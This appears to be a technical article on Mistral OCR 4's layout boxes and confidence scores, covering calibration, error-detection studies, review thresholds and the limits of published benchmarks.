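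Each word in Azure's output has an outline on the page, a confidence score and a place in the extracted text. Microsoft's *Analyze document API response* explains that every element is linked to its place in the full text, so a program can start from a doubtful word in the text and find it on the scan. Table cells have regions too, but the standard record for a cell has no confidence score. Microsoft added scores for tables, rows and cells to its custom extraction models, which customers train on their own forms. According to *Azure Content Understanding Layout*, a newer Microsoft service returns positions for everything it extracts, including words and tables.

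| Service | Line boxes | Word boxes | Table cell boxes | Word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR 4 | No | No | No | Yes, but with no position on the page |
| Google Enterprise Document OCR | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes, with a box |
| Amazon Textract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a box |
| Azure Document Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a box |

OCR 4 is behind all three on this measure. The comparison covers only what the services return, and a service that returns more boxes doesn't necessarily read text better or place its boxes more accurately. But a company that must locate single words or cells on a scan can't do it with OCR 4 alone.

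A program that needs the position of a single word can combine OCR 4 with another tool. A PDF made on a computer rather than scanned usually already contains the positions of its text, so the program can look up the word there and use the block's box to narrow the search. For scans, a second OCR program can supply the word boxes. In *Mistral OCR 3*, a discussion that pember started on the forum Hacker News in December 2025, a user called vrc described a setup in which the free program Tesseract found the words and characters and Mistral's model then read the cropped images. Another user argued that older OCR services give precise boxes but understand documents less well, and that their errors are typos within words, while vision-language models can misread whole sentences.

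With OCR 4, one could also run both programs on the whole page and match their words afterward. Matching is easy where both read the same word. They are more likely to disagree on a smudged number, so the matching may fail on the number the clerk most needs to see.

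## What do the page, block and word scores contain?

OCR 4 returns confidence scores only if a program asks for them, and the program has to choose one level of detail for the whole request. The setting is `confidence_scores_granularity`, and Mistral AI gives it three values:

| Value | Average and minimum for each page | Scores for each block | Scores for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| `page` | Yes | No | No |
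| `block` | Yes | Yes, if the request also asks for blocks | No |
| `word` | Yes | No | Yes |

According to the launch post, every request "always returns" confidence scores, but according to the documentation, the scores depend on the setting. Opper's *OCR*, the reference page for a gateway to models from Mistral and others, also describes the scores as dependent on the setting. It lists only `page` and `word` as values for that setting, even for OCR 4.1, so a programmer who reads only that page will not learn about block scores.

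A forum post shows that page and word scores existed almost six weeks before the release of OCR 4, although a notebook from Mistral AI dates them to that release. On May 14, 2026, Vu Thi Mai Linh (2026) reported in *Azure Mistral OCR API does not support confidence_scores_granularity parameter* that the Azure version of Mistral OCR rejected this parameter. A Microsoft moderator confirmed this and added that Mistral's own service accepted both `word` and `page`. Microsoft's page for OCR 4.0 mentions the scores but not the parameter, so companies using Azure should check that it works there.

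### Eight entries for six words

Mistral's sample of word scores is a page with the heading "Mistral OCR" and one sentence, "Extracting text with confidence." The page has six words, but the list of word scores has eight entries. Each entry consists of a piece of text, its score and its `start_index`. In this table, ␣ stands for a space and ↵ for a line break:

| Text | Start | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
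| # | 0 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| ␣Mistral | 1 | 8 | 0.9998 |
| ␣OCR | 9 | 4 | 0.9991 |
| ↵↵ | 13 | 2 | 0.9996 |
| Extracting | 15 | 10 | 0.9987 |
| ␣text | 25 | 5 | 0.9823 |
| ␣with | 30 | 5 | 0.9945 |
| ␣confidence. | 35 | 12 | 0.9976 |

The entries are pieces of Markdown, so they include the number sign that marks the heading and the blank line below it. Most of the words have a space in front, and the last one has its full stop attached. A program that looks for an entry equal to "confidence" will find none unless it first strips the spaces and punctuation.

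The sample has no numbers, so it doesn't show whether an amount like 1,284.00 would be one entry or several. If it is split into several, a program should use the lowest of their scores, since one wrong digit makes the whole amount wrong.

Mistral also doesn't explain how it calculates the score of a single entry. If OCR 4 writes its text token by token, a long word may consist of several tokens, each with its own probability. If a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, multiplying them gives 0.58, averaging gives 0.86, and taking the lowest gives 0.60. The same reading could therefore look doubtful or fairly safe, depending on the method.

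Each start position is a character offset from the beginning of the page's Markdown. The entry for "Mistral" starts at 1 and is eight characters long, so the next entry starts at 9. The positions and lengths are consistent across all eight entries, and the last one ends at 47, the length of the page's Markdown.

The notebook's code uses these positions to color each word by its score. For each entry, it colors the Markdown text at that position only if it matches the entry's text. It works from the last word to the first because each color mark adds characters, which shifts the position of everything after it. For the same reason, it inserts the page's pictures after coloring the words.

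The code is in Python, which counts a simple emoji as one character, while JavaScript counts it as two. The same is true of some rare Chinese characters. If Mistral counts as Python does, a JavaScript program will be off by one more position after each of these characters.

### Why the page average hides a bad word

The sample page has an `average_page_confidence_score` of 0.9946 and a `minimum_page_confidence_score` of 0.9823. The minimum equals the lowest word score, which belongs to "text". The average, however, differs from the mean of the eight word scores, which is 0.9964 (7.9715 / 8).

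Mistral's guide has no formula for the average. Leaving out the number sign and the blank line gives 0.9953, and weighting each entry by its length gives 0.9965, so neither explains the difference. A typing error is the most likely explanation, because 0.9946 is 0.9964 with the last two digits swapped. Someone probably wrote the sample by hand, since its request is for the 29-page machine-learning paper but its response is this two-line page.

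Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose a page has 500 words, of which 499 score 0.999 and one scores 0.40:

average = (499 × 0.999 + 0.40) / 500 = 0.998

The lowest word score on the page is 0.40, but the average is practically the same as on a page with no doubtful words, where every word scores 0.998. If the word at 0.40 is the amount due on an invoice, the average gives the clerk no reason to check it.

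The effect also depends on the length of the page. If one word on a page of *n* words scores *s* and the others score *r*, the word scoring *s* lowers the average by (*r* − *s*)/*n*. On the 500-word page, that is 0.001. On a page of eight words, the same doubtful word would lower the average by 0.075, to 0.924. A program that holds back pages with an average below 0.95 would hold back the short page but not the long one.

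The minimum also has weaknesses. A page's minimum can be 0.40 whether one word scored that low or fifty did, and the lowest score may belong to something as minor as a comma. Longer pages tend to have lower minimums because they contain more words. If one word in a thousand scores below 0.60, and such words are spread at random, about 5% of 50-word pages will contain at least one, compared with 39% of 500-word pages.

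The page's average and minimum scores are more useful together. An example response from Opper has a page average of 0.97 and a minimum of 0.32. On a page of 500 words, a single word at 0.32 among words at 0.999 would leave the average at 0.998. If the example's page is about that long, an average of 0.97 means that many other words also scored below 0.999. The program would need the word scores to count or locate them.

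Some other tools offer a figure between the two. The open-source document converter Docling reports the mean along with a fifth-percentile score meant to show the worst areas of a page (Docling's *Confidence scores* describes both). This percentile drops when a corner of the page is badly scanned, but not when a single number is smudged. On the 500-word page, the fifth percentile of the word scores would be 0.999.

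OCR 4 has no score for a whole document, so a program must combine the page scores itself. Averaging them would make the problem worse, because one word at 0.40 in a 40-page contract of 20,000 words lowers the average by only 0.00003. Taking the lowest of the page minimums at least identifies the page that contains the word.

### Block scores and the separate score for the type

From OCR 4.1 on, each block can have three scores. Two of them, `average_content_confidence_score` and `minimum_content_confidence_score`, concern the text in the block. The third, `block_type_confidence_score`, concerns the label. Mistral's sample has these values:

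| Block | Content average | Content minimum | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `title` | 0.9982 | 0.9921 | 0.9999 |
| `image` | null | null | 0.9998 |
| `caption` | 0.9965 | 0.9874 | 0.9997 |
| `text` | 0.9941 | 0.9820 | 0.9998 |

The type score is separate because a model can have high confidence in a block's words but low confidence in its type. A footnote in a contract might have a content average of 0.99 and a type score of 0.55 for the label `footer`. A program that discards footers could keep this one for human review. The table with the stained total on the furniture invoice would instead have a high type score and a low content minimum. OCR 4 returns a score only for the label it chose, so the output doesn't show which other label was a close alternative.

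None of the three scores covers the bounding box. A block can have high scores for its text and type even if its box cuts off a line. A paragraph that the model missed has no block, so it has no score.

Mistral doesn't specify whether the content average is taken over words, tokens or characters. Extend, another document service, defines its block average and minimum over the confidence scores of the words in the region, according to its notice *OCR word confidence on parse chunk and block metadata*.

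The content scores can be null (no value) when a block has no text, and Mistral gives images as an example. A program that treats null as zero would send every logo to the clerk as a failed reading. The scores may also be null for an illegible signature, because its content is an empty string. If so, a search for low scores would miss it, and the program would also need to look for empty signature blocks.

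A program should also handle missing scores. In Mistral's seven-block sample, the equation, list and footer have no scores, although Mistral documents them for every block. The sample also lacks the page's average and minimum scores, which the `block` setting should return too. The omissions are probably careless mistakes in a hand-written sample, but a program that expects every field would crash on it.

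### Finding the block that contains a doubtful word

The clerk checking the furniture invoice needs to know which word is doubtful and where it is on the scan. But word entries have no coordinates, and one request can't return both block scores and word scores. Sending the page twice, once with each setting, would double the cost and still not connect the words to the blocks.

A request for word scores can also return blocks, with their boxes and types but without scores. A program can use the Markdown to match the word scores to the blocks. With OCR 4.0, this matching was the only way to get a score for a block.

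The page with the scored blocks shows how the matching works. Its Markdown begins with the paper's title, a placeholder for the figure, and the caption "Figure 1: Illustration of our proposed method ATC." The program goes through the blocks in reading order and looks for each one's content in the Markdown, always starting where the previous block ended:

1. The title's content is 68 characters long. The program finds it at position 2, after the number sign and a space, so the title covers positions 2 to 70.
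2. The image has no text, but its `image_id` leads to the placeholder, at 72 to 97.
3. The caption is 50 characters long and covers 99 to 149.
4. The main paragraph starts at 151.

Suppose the entry for "ATC." has a score of 0.58 and a start position of 144. The word belongs to the caption because 144 is between the caption's start and end positions, 99 and 149. The program can then frame the caption's box, from (294, 640) to (943, 690).

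The program should check whether a word's entry overlaps the block, because the entry often begins with the space before the word and the block's content doesn't. In the eight-entry sample, the entry for "Mistral" starts at 1, but the heading's text starts at 2. A program that only checked whether the entry started inside the block would lose the first word of that heading.

Once the program has assigned every word to a block, it can calculate the average and minimum word scores for each block. These may differ slightly from Mistral's block scores, since the exact formula is unknown. The program can't calculate the type score this way, so anyone who needs it has to use the `block` setting.

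The matching can go wrong when a phrase occurs more than once. Searching forward from the previous block solves the simple cases. But suppose a form has the answer "Not applicable" in five places, each in its own block, and the Markdown has the first one as "**Not** applicable", with asterisks for bold type that the block's content lacks. The program will then match the first block to the second answer, and each of the next three blocks to the answer after its own, leaving the last block without a match. If the second answer contains a doubtful word, the program will draw the frame around the first answer instead. To prevent this, the program can reject any match that skips a long stretch of text and leave that block unmatched.

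Tables need a different method if the program has asked for them separately, because their words and scores are then in the table's own entry rather than the page's Markdown. The start positions there presumably refer to the table's text. The program can find the block with the same `table_id` and use its box.

Headers and footers may lack word scores when a program requests them in their own fields. Mistral AI then separates them from the main text, and the documentation describes word scores only for pages and tables. If the bank details at the foot of the invoice are in a separate field, a misread account number may have no word score. A program that needs one can leave the footer in the main text and identify it by its block type.

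## How far can a confidence score be trusted?

Some models' confidence scores come close to the actual chance that a word is right, so that about 99% of words scored 0.99 are correct, but other models' scores don't. The only way to find out is to compare the scores with words that a person has checked. Mistral AI recommends the scores as a way to use human checkers efficiently, but it reports no such comparison in its launch post for OCR 4.0 or its documentation for OCR 4.1. Research on other vision-language models gives some idea of what to expect, and users can test the scores on their own documents.

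### From token probabilities to a word score

At each step, a model that generates text calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and its confidence scores usually come from these probabilities. Suppose it has written "1,2" of the stained total on the furniture invoice. It might give "3" a probability of 0.61, "8" 0.35, and all other tokens together 0.04. It normally writes the most probable token, which is wrong in this case, and the software can keep 0.61 as that token's score.

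To combine the probabilities of several tokens into one score, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use the geometric mean, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens:

*s* = exp((1/*n*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>*)

Because the confidence score is an average, it can be high even when one token in a long number has a low probability. If an account number has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.999 and one with 0.50, the score is 0.93, but the model's probability for the whole number is only 0.50.

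Mistral has not disclosed how OCR 4 calculates its confidence scores. It could adjust the model's probabilities before returning them, or use a separate model to score the finished text.

If the scores come from token probabilities, they measure how likely each token is given the image and the text so far, which is not quite the chance that the word matches the page. If a model misreads the start of "Keller" as "Kol", the ending "ler" gets a high probability even though it completes the wrong name.

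### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A model's scores are calibrated if they match its results, so that about 90% of the words scored 0.9 are right. To measure this, a tester sorts checked words into bands by score and compares each band's average score with the share of its words that are right. This table shows invented results for 1,000 words, 20 of them wrong:

| Score | Words | Wrong | Average score | Share right | Gap |
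|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 900 | 9 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.008 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 50 | 3 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30 | 3 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Below 0.70 | 20 | 5 | 0.550 | 0.750 | 0.200 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by its number of words:

ECE = Σ (words in band / all words) × |share right − average score|

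Here it is 0.9 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.020 + 0.03 × 0.100 + 0.02 × 0.200 = 0.015, which is close to the 0 that a perfect model would have. Even so, nine of the 20 wrong words have scores of 0.99 or more, and a clerk who checked only the words below 0.99 would miss all nine.

To find errors, you need a score that is lower for wrong words than for right ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. In the example it is about 0.74, counting two words in the same band as a tie.

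A score can be well calibrated and still be little help in finding errors. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small vision-language model to name the food in photographs and state its confidence as a number. The expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.011, because the model was right about 90% of the time and nearly always gave a number close to 90%. But the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

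The ECE also depends on how the tester divides the scores into bands, and it can hide poor calibration in one group of documents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends separate results for each kind of document and level of risk. It also recommends testing confidence on the unit that a program will act on, such as a field or a table. If OCR 4 reads every word of a bank statement correctly but puts an amount in the credit column instead of the debit column, the entry is wrong even though the high score for each word may be justified.

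### How errors add up over a page

Even accurate scores of 0.999 leave many pages with a mistake. If each of a page's 500 words is right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent of each other, the chance of an error-free page is

0.999<sup>500</sup> = 0.61

About four pages in ten would contain at least one wrong word. For 95% of pages to be free of errors, each word would need a 0.9999 probability of being correct, or one error in 10,000 words.

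In practice, errors tend to cluster, for example where a fold crosses several lines. The 500-word page has half an error on average, so if errors always came in groups of ten, about 5% of such pages would have a group and the other 95% would have no errors. The calculation assuming independent errors is still useful because it shows why a word score shouldn't be read as a page score.

A program that needs only a few items from each page faces less risk. If it takes five one-word fields from an invoice and each is right with probability 0.999, all five are right 99.5% of the time. But the fields that matter may be harder to read than the average word, especially if they are handwritten.

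### Plausible words that are not on the page

Older OCR programs mainly confuse shapes, such as "rn" and "m", and the result is often not a word. A vision-language model has also learned which words tend to follow each other, which helps it read faint print but can also lead it to replace what is on the page with something more common. If a contract allows 41 days for payment, a model that has learned from many contracts with 14 or 30 days could write one of those instead. The probability it gives that number would come partly from those other contracts, not just from the page.

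In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested how much OCR models depend on familiar language by giving them clean images of Ancient Greek and Arabic text with the characters scrambled. With the heaviest scrambling, the median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 percentage points for five vision-language models, compared with 3 to 6 points for two traditional OCR programs. The vision-language models may have been "repairing" the nonsense, but they may also have trouble with unfamiliar sequences of characters.

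To separate these explanations, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared each token's probability with and without the image for three of the models on real Greek pages. When olmOCR-2-7B replaced one real word with another, the image added less to the probability than when the model confused similar shapes. Those wrong words were likely even without the page. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so its substitutions seem to start from something in the image. A high token probability can therefore come mostly from language in one model and mostly from the page in another. Nobody outside Mistral can run this comparison on OCR 4 because its weights are not public.

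Such errors can occur even where the print is easy to read. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 open OCR systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The vision-language models generally made fewer character errors than the traditional programs, but some added names to lists of people or replaced one person or country with another. Most of the substitutions occurred where the print was clearly legible. Because people use the archive to investigate human rights abuses, an invented name can matter more than many misspellings.

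The models also rarely flagged unreadable text, although Gardella and colleagues told those that accept free-form instructions to mark it as illegible. On a patch with no readable text, most of the models whose output they show still wrote plausible words, which differed between models. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) presents a benchmark for this problem, with artificially damaged identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. Gardella and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results don't show whether invented text tends to have low probabilities. If it does, a confidence threshold would catch much of it.

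Text that the model skips has no score, so no threshold can catch it. Some models in the Uruguayan test left out the beginning, middle or end of a page. If OCR 4 dropped the last paragraph of a contract and read the rest well, both the page average and the page minimum would be high. Other models got stuck repeating text, often at long rows of dots. Repeated text may also score well, since each repetition makes the next one more likely.

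Text that the model missed needs a separate check. A program can look for ink outside all the bounding boxes, or run a second OCR program and compare the number of words. Both checks produce false alarms, for example from stains, but they don't depend on the model's scores.

### What studies of error detection have found

Token probabilities can detect errors very well. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), another study by Ferdous, tested two small models on 100 food photographs with four possible answers each, then repeated the test with 18 kinds and degrees of image damage, such as blur and glare. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the average token probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92 on clean photographs, and the AUROC stayed above 0.9 in most other conditions. Results for the second model, SmolVLM, were weaker and more variable.

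The scores failed when the photographs were very dark. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, but its average token probability fell by only about 0.06. Its AUROC dropped to 0.62, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 photographs. Naming a dish from four options is also much easier than transcribing a page, where the model must get every character right.

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,339 fields from real invoices, and it got about 27% of them wrong. The average log-probability of a field's tokens had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.245. A threshold of 0.5 on this score would have accepted every field, including the wrong ones.

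The token probabilities contained more information than their average alone. Kumar trained a classifier on several statistics, including the lowest token probability and how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. On 267 fields held back for testing, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.880. A classifier that used evidence from a separate OCR service, Amazon Textract, reached 0.896. Combining these signals with others, such as image sharpness and a second extraction by GPT-4o, raised the AUROC to 0.928.

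At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, started from a weaker signal, the confidence that two models stated in words. They added evidence such as the sharpness of the print, whether a value stood in its usual place on the page, and whether a second model agreed. The combined score separated right fields from wrong ones much better:

| Study and task | Score | AUROC |
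|---|---|---|
| Ferdous, food in clean photographs | Average token probability | 0.92 |
| Ferdous, food in very dark photographs | Average token probability | 0.62 |
| Kumar, invoice fields | Average token log-probability | 0.705 |
| Kumar, invoice fields | Classifier on token statistics | 0.880 |
| Kumar, invoice fields | Classifier on all signals | 0.928 |
| Jin and colleagues, invoices and order forms | Confidence stated in words | 0.55 to 0.74 |
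| Jin and colleagues, invoices and order forms | Classifier on combined evidence | 0.91 to 0.997 |

The tasks and models differ too much for a ranking. But within each of the two document studies, a score combined with outside evidence did much better than a simple score alone. A user of OCR 4 can't get all the token statistics that Kumar's classifier uses, but could combine a word's score with a second OCR reading and simple checks, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to the total.

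Jin and colleagues had each model read every document five times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. In most of their tests, this score was no better than the model's stated confidence. A model that misreads a figure for a systematic reason often gives the same wrong figure every time.

Changing the image slightly before each reading works better. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five versions of each cropped word, the original and four slightly shifted or resized copies. They accepted a reading only if enough versions agreed and the text was not implausibly long for the image. They compared this method with accepting readings whose average token log-probability was above a threshold, which they set so that both methods accepted about the same number of words.

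For GLM-OCR, a model built for OCR, the threshold held back about 5% of the words in one test set. It reduced the average character error rate from 6.3% to 4.4%, close to the agreement method's 4.0%. The agreement method was better at stopping the worst errors, in which the output had at least two character errors for each character in the true word. There were 3.7 such errors per 1,000 words with no filter, 2.2 with the threshold and 0.7 with the agreement method. The agreement method took about 4.5 times as much computing time, measured on another of the models.

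Errors can also be found by comparing the outputs of different models. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) runs several vision-language models on the same image and sends the image to a stronger model if their outputs differ too much. This takes more computation than reading a score, but it can reveal a confident error that only one of the models makes.

The most direct alternative is to use the model's internal activity. Yao and colleagues trained small classifiers on this activity in two models while the models answered questions about text in images and videos. The best classifiers led to the right decision about whether to give or withhold an answer 74% to 75% of the time, compared with about 67% for token probabilities. This method needs the model's weights, so OCR 4's users can't apply it.

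### Estimating the error rate of a new batch

A user can find out how OCR 4's scores behave by checking a sample by hand. The sample can then help estimate how many errors a new, unchecked batch contains. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, describes a method for this. Mistral AI happens to use the same paper as its sample document.

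The method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses a threshold as a measuring point. For OCR, it would work like this:

1. Take 1,000 words from many different documents and compare OCR 4's reading with the page. Suppose 20 words, or 2%, are wrong.
2. Sort the 1,000 scores and set the threshold just above the 20 lowest, so that 2% of the scores are below it. In the table of score bands, this gives a threshold of 0.70.
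3. Run OCR 4 on the new batch and count the scores below 0.70. If they make up 5% of the batch, predict that 5% of its words are wrong.

The number of words below the threshold can equal the number of errors even when most of those words are right. In the example, both numbers are 20, but 15 of the 20 words below 0.70 are right, and 15 wrong words have higher scores.

The prediction for a new batch is correct only if the groups cancel out there too:

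right words below the threshold = wrong words above the threshold

Suppose the new batch has 10,000 words and 500 of them score below 0.70. If 350 of those 500 are right, only 150 are wrong, so the prediction of 500 errors is correct only if 350 of the words scoring 0.70 or higher are also wrong. Nobody can confirm this without checking some of the words.

The sample size also limits the precision of the estimate. With 20 errors in 1,000 words, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The range is wider if the words come from only a few pages, because words on the same page often share the same problem.

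### When the estimate fails

The method works best when the new documents are harder in a way that the scores reflect. If a scanner's glass gets dirty, OCR 4 may make more errors and give more low scores, in which case the estimate will rise with the error rate.

Estimating the error rate from the share of scores below 0.70 fails when the model makes a new kind of error with high confidence. For example, a new supplier might use a typeface in which the model reads 1 as 7, always with a score above 0.99. If this makes another 3% of the words wrong, the true error rate rises from 2% to 5%, but the share of scores below 0.70 is still 2%, so the method still predicts 2%. The method can also overestimate the error rate. Faint but legible print could push 5% of the scores below the threshold while only 2% of the words are wrong.

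The estimate does not include skipped words, so the person checking the sample should compare the whole page with the output and count omissions separately.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can solve this problem in general. Without some assumption about how the new data differ from the old, estimating a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data. They tested their own method on images and text, but not on OCR. Mistral's documentation includes a table of their results, as transcribed by OCR 3. In one test with animal photographs, their method's estimates were off by about 4 percentage points on average when the new photographs showed the same subgroups of animals as before, and by about 14 points when the subgroups were unfamiliar. A simpler method, which uses the average confidence score as the estimate of accuracy, was off by about 10 and 26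 points.

For OCR, an unfamiliar subgroup could be a new supplier, language or type of form. The safest response is to check a small random sample from it before relying on the old threshold. The sample must include high-scoring words, because checking only low-scoring ones would miss errors with high scores, such as the supplier's misread 1s.

### Choosing which words to check

The threshold that estimates the error rate is a poor guide to which words a person should check. In the example, a clerk who looked only at the 20 words below 0.70 would find just five of the 20 errors. To choose a threshold for checking, the user can work out from the sample what each option would achieve:

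| Check all words below | Words to check | Errors found | Errors left | Error rate among unchecked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 50 | 8 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 11 | 9 | 1.0% |

The clerk would find just over half the errors by checking a tenth of the words. A user who can accept a 1% error rate among unchecked words could choose a threshold of 0.99. If the target is 0.1%, no threshold in this example is suitable unless the user checks nearly every word, so they would need other evidence, such as a second reading.

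Test results also look slightly too good if the user chooses the threshold and tests it on the same words. Testing it on a second sample gives a fairer result. That sample must be large if the target is strict. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted words with no errors.

Jin and colleagues use a formal version of this approach. They test thresholds on a separate set of checked fields and accept one only if the results show, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate is below a set limit. With a limit of 10%, their combined score let 49% to 72% of fields through without review, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% for the models' own confidence signals. But a 10% limit is very loose for payments, and the guarantee again holds only if new documents are like the checked ones.

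The sample should contain enough of the particular items a program acts on. A thousand words from ordinary invoices may include only a few totals, and the error rate could be 2% over all words but 10% for handwritten amounts. A company that pays invoices automatically should check several hundred totals and choose a separate threshold for them.

The same sample can improve calibration. In the example, 94% of the words with scores from 0.90 to 0.99 are right, so a program could replace their scores with 0.94. Kumar used a more refined version of this correction, which reduced the ECE of the combined score from 0.199 to 0.034. But the AUROC barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926, because the correction hardly changes the order of the scores. In the example, it would lower all 900 scores in the top band to 0.990, so the nine wrong words would have the same score as the right ones.

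### Why a model change needs a new threshold

A threshold is reliable only for the model version it was set for. A new version can make fewer errors and still give lower scores, for instance if its training discouraged extreme probabilities. If 5% of its scores fell below the old threshold of 0.70 but only 1% of its words were wrong, the program would predict five times as many errors as there were. If the new version gave higher scores to both right and wrong words, the program would miss more errors.

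A technical change that barely affects a model's accuracy can still make its confidence scores worse at separating correct from incorrect output. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous compressed Qwen2-VL-2B by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

Ferdous also set a threshold on clean photographs and applied it to damaged ones. With the small compressed model, wrong answers scored above the threshold in 2% of all cases on clean photographs and 12% under strong glare. A larger model from the same family had no wrong answers above the threshold in either case, because its scores fell when its answers became unreliable. However, only 44% of its answers passed the threshold under glare, compared with 90% on clean photographs. How well a threshold works on damaged images therefore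 also depends on the model.

Companies that moved from OCR 4.0 to 4.1 should have tested their thresholds again, since Mistral has not said whether the two versions' scores are comparable. The switch can go unnoticed in a program that uses the model name `mistral-ocr-latest`, because that name always refers to Mistral's newest OCR model and the program's code doesn't have to change. Each response includes the model's name in its `model` field, so a program can stop applying a threshold when that name changes.

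A user who has kept the checked pages and their correct text can set a new threshold without more manual work. The program can run the same pages through the new version, compare the output with the correct text, and recalculate the error rate and threshold.

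## What has been tested, and what has not?

The four test results Mistral published with the release of OCR 4.0 all concern the content the model extracts. None measures how closely the boxes fit, how often the block types are right, or how well the model's confidence scores match its actual accuracy. The most direct outside test of the boxes comes from LlamaIndex, which sells a competing product and tested OCR 4.1 in November 2026.

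### Mistral's own tests

| Test | Material | What it measures | OCR 4.0's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | More than 600 documents in more than 12 languages | How often people prefer OCR 4's output to a competitor's | 72% on average |
| OlmOCRBench | Public benchmark | Share of pass-or-fail checks passed | 85.20 |
| OmniDocBench | Public benchmark | Similarity to a reference transcription | 93.07 |
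| Crawl Multilingual | Mistral's internal test, eight language groups | Not explained | 0.98 |

For the preference test, Mistral AI got documents from outside vendors to represent real industry use. Independent annotators compared OCR 4's output with each competitor's without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred OCR 4's output to each competitor's on most documents.

Human annotators can ignore harmless formatting differences that would lower an automatic score. But they only compare two outputs, so the one they prefer can still contain a wrong total. They may also miss a wrong digit in an output that looks tidy. The launch post doesn't explain what the annotators looked for, whether they saw boxes and labels, or how Mistral counted ties. For example, if 150 of 600 comparisons were ties and Mistral left them out, 324 wins would give a 72% win rate, even though annotators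 preferred OCR 4 on only 54% of the documents.

OCR 4 led in all eight language groups on Crawl Multilingual. One group combines Hindi and Japanese with languages such as Georgian, Armenian and Tamil, so its average is weak evidence about any one of them.

Mistral also ran the competing systems itself, so a competitor run with unsuitable settings could look much worse than it is. Settings made a large difference in LlamaIndex's later test, where OCR 4.1 scored 1.2 out of 100 on charts by default and 29.8 with annotations turned on.

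The launch post also quotes two customers but gives no data to support their claims. An engineer at Rogo says OCR 4 matched leading document parsers on financial questions at about an eighth of the cost and a seventeenth of the latency. An engineer at Anaqua says Mistral OCR is about four times as fast per page as the company's current provider.

### What the two public benchmarks score

OlmOCRBench consists of small pass-or-fail checks, which the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* compares to software tests. One check might require a certain sentence to appear in the output, and another might require a table cell to have a certain neighbor. Headers and footers must be absent. Because each check is pass-or-fail, a wrong amount can lower the score by no more than a leftover page header does.

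OmniDocBench, which Ouyang and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, covers nine kinds of pages, including newspapers, slides and handwritten notes. It compares the output with a full reference transcription. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, gives this formula for the overall score:

overall = (100 × (1 − text edit distance) + table TEDS + formula CDM) / 3

The edit distance is the number of characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the text. TEDS compares tables as trees of rows and cells, and CDM compares how formulas look when drawn. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

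The formula gives little weight to a single serious error. If a contract page has 3,000 characters and the model gets one digit of the price wrong, the edit distance is 1/3,000. That lowers the page's text score by 0.03 points and the overall score by 0.01.

OmniDocBench contains boxes and 19 layout categories, which researchers can use to test layout separately. But the overall score doesn't include them, so a system could score 93.07 even if it misplaced every box and mislabeled every paragraph.

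### Are the benchmarks too hard on OCR 4?

Mistral examined the mismatches behind its scores and concluded that most were faults in the scoring. It lists five kinds:

| Fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference text | The reference misspells an author's name, so the correct spelling counts as an error |
| Equivalent formulas | Two LaTeX versions look the same on the page but count as different |
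| Split equations | OCR 4 returns an equation in several pieces, and the scoring program can't match them to the reference |
| Column order | A word that continues in the next column, such as "certifi-cates", counts as a reading-order error |
| Headers and footers | Mistral strips them before scoring, but a page's title can have the same words as its header, and the check then wrongly flags the title |

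These problems are plausible, and LlamaIndex found similar ones in its own work. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some rules in the company's first benchmark expected the value of the wrong bar in a chart. But two of Mistral's complaints should matter less on OmniDocBench. CDM is meant to handle formulas that look alike, and the matching in version 1.6 is less sensitive to how a system splits the page, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026).

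Mistral also claims that the faults penalize correct output more often than they reward incorrect output. The audit it describes can't establish this, because it covered only mismatches, not the outputs that passed. Suppose OCR 4 fails 150 of 1,000 checks and 100 of those failures are unfair. If 12% of the 850 passes are undeserved, that makes 102, and the score is slightly too high.

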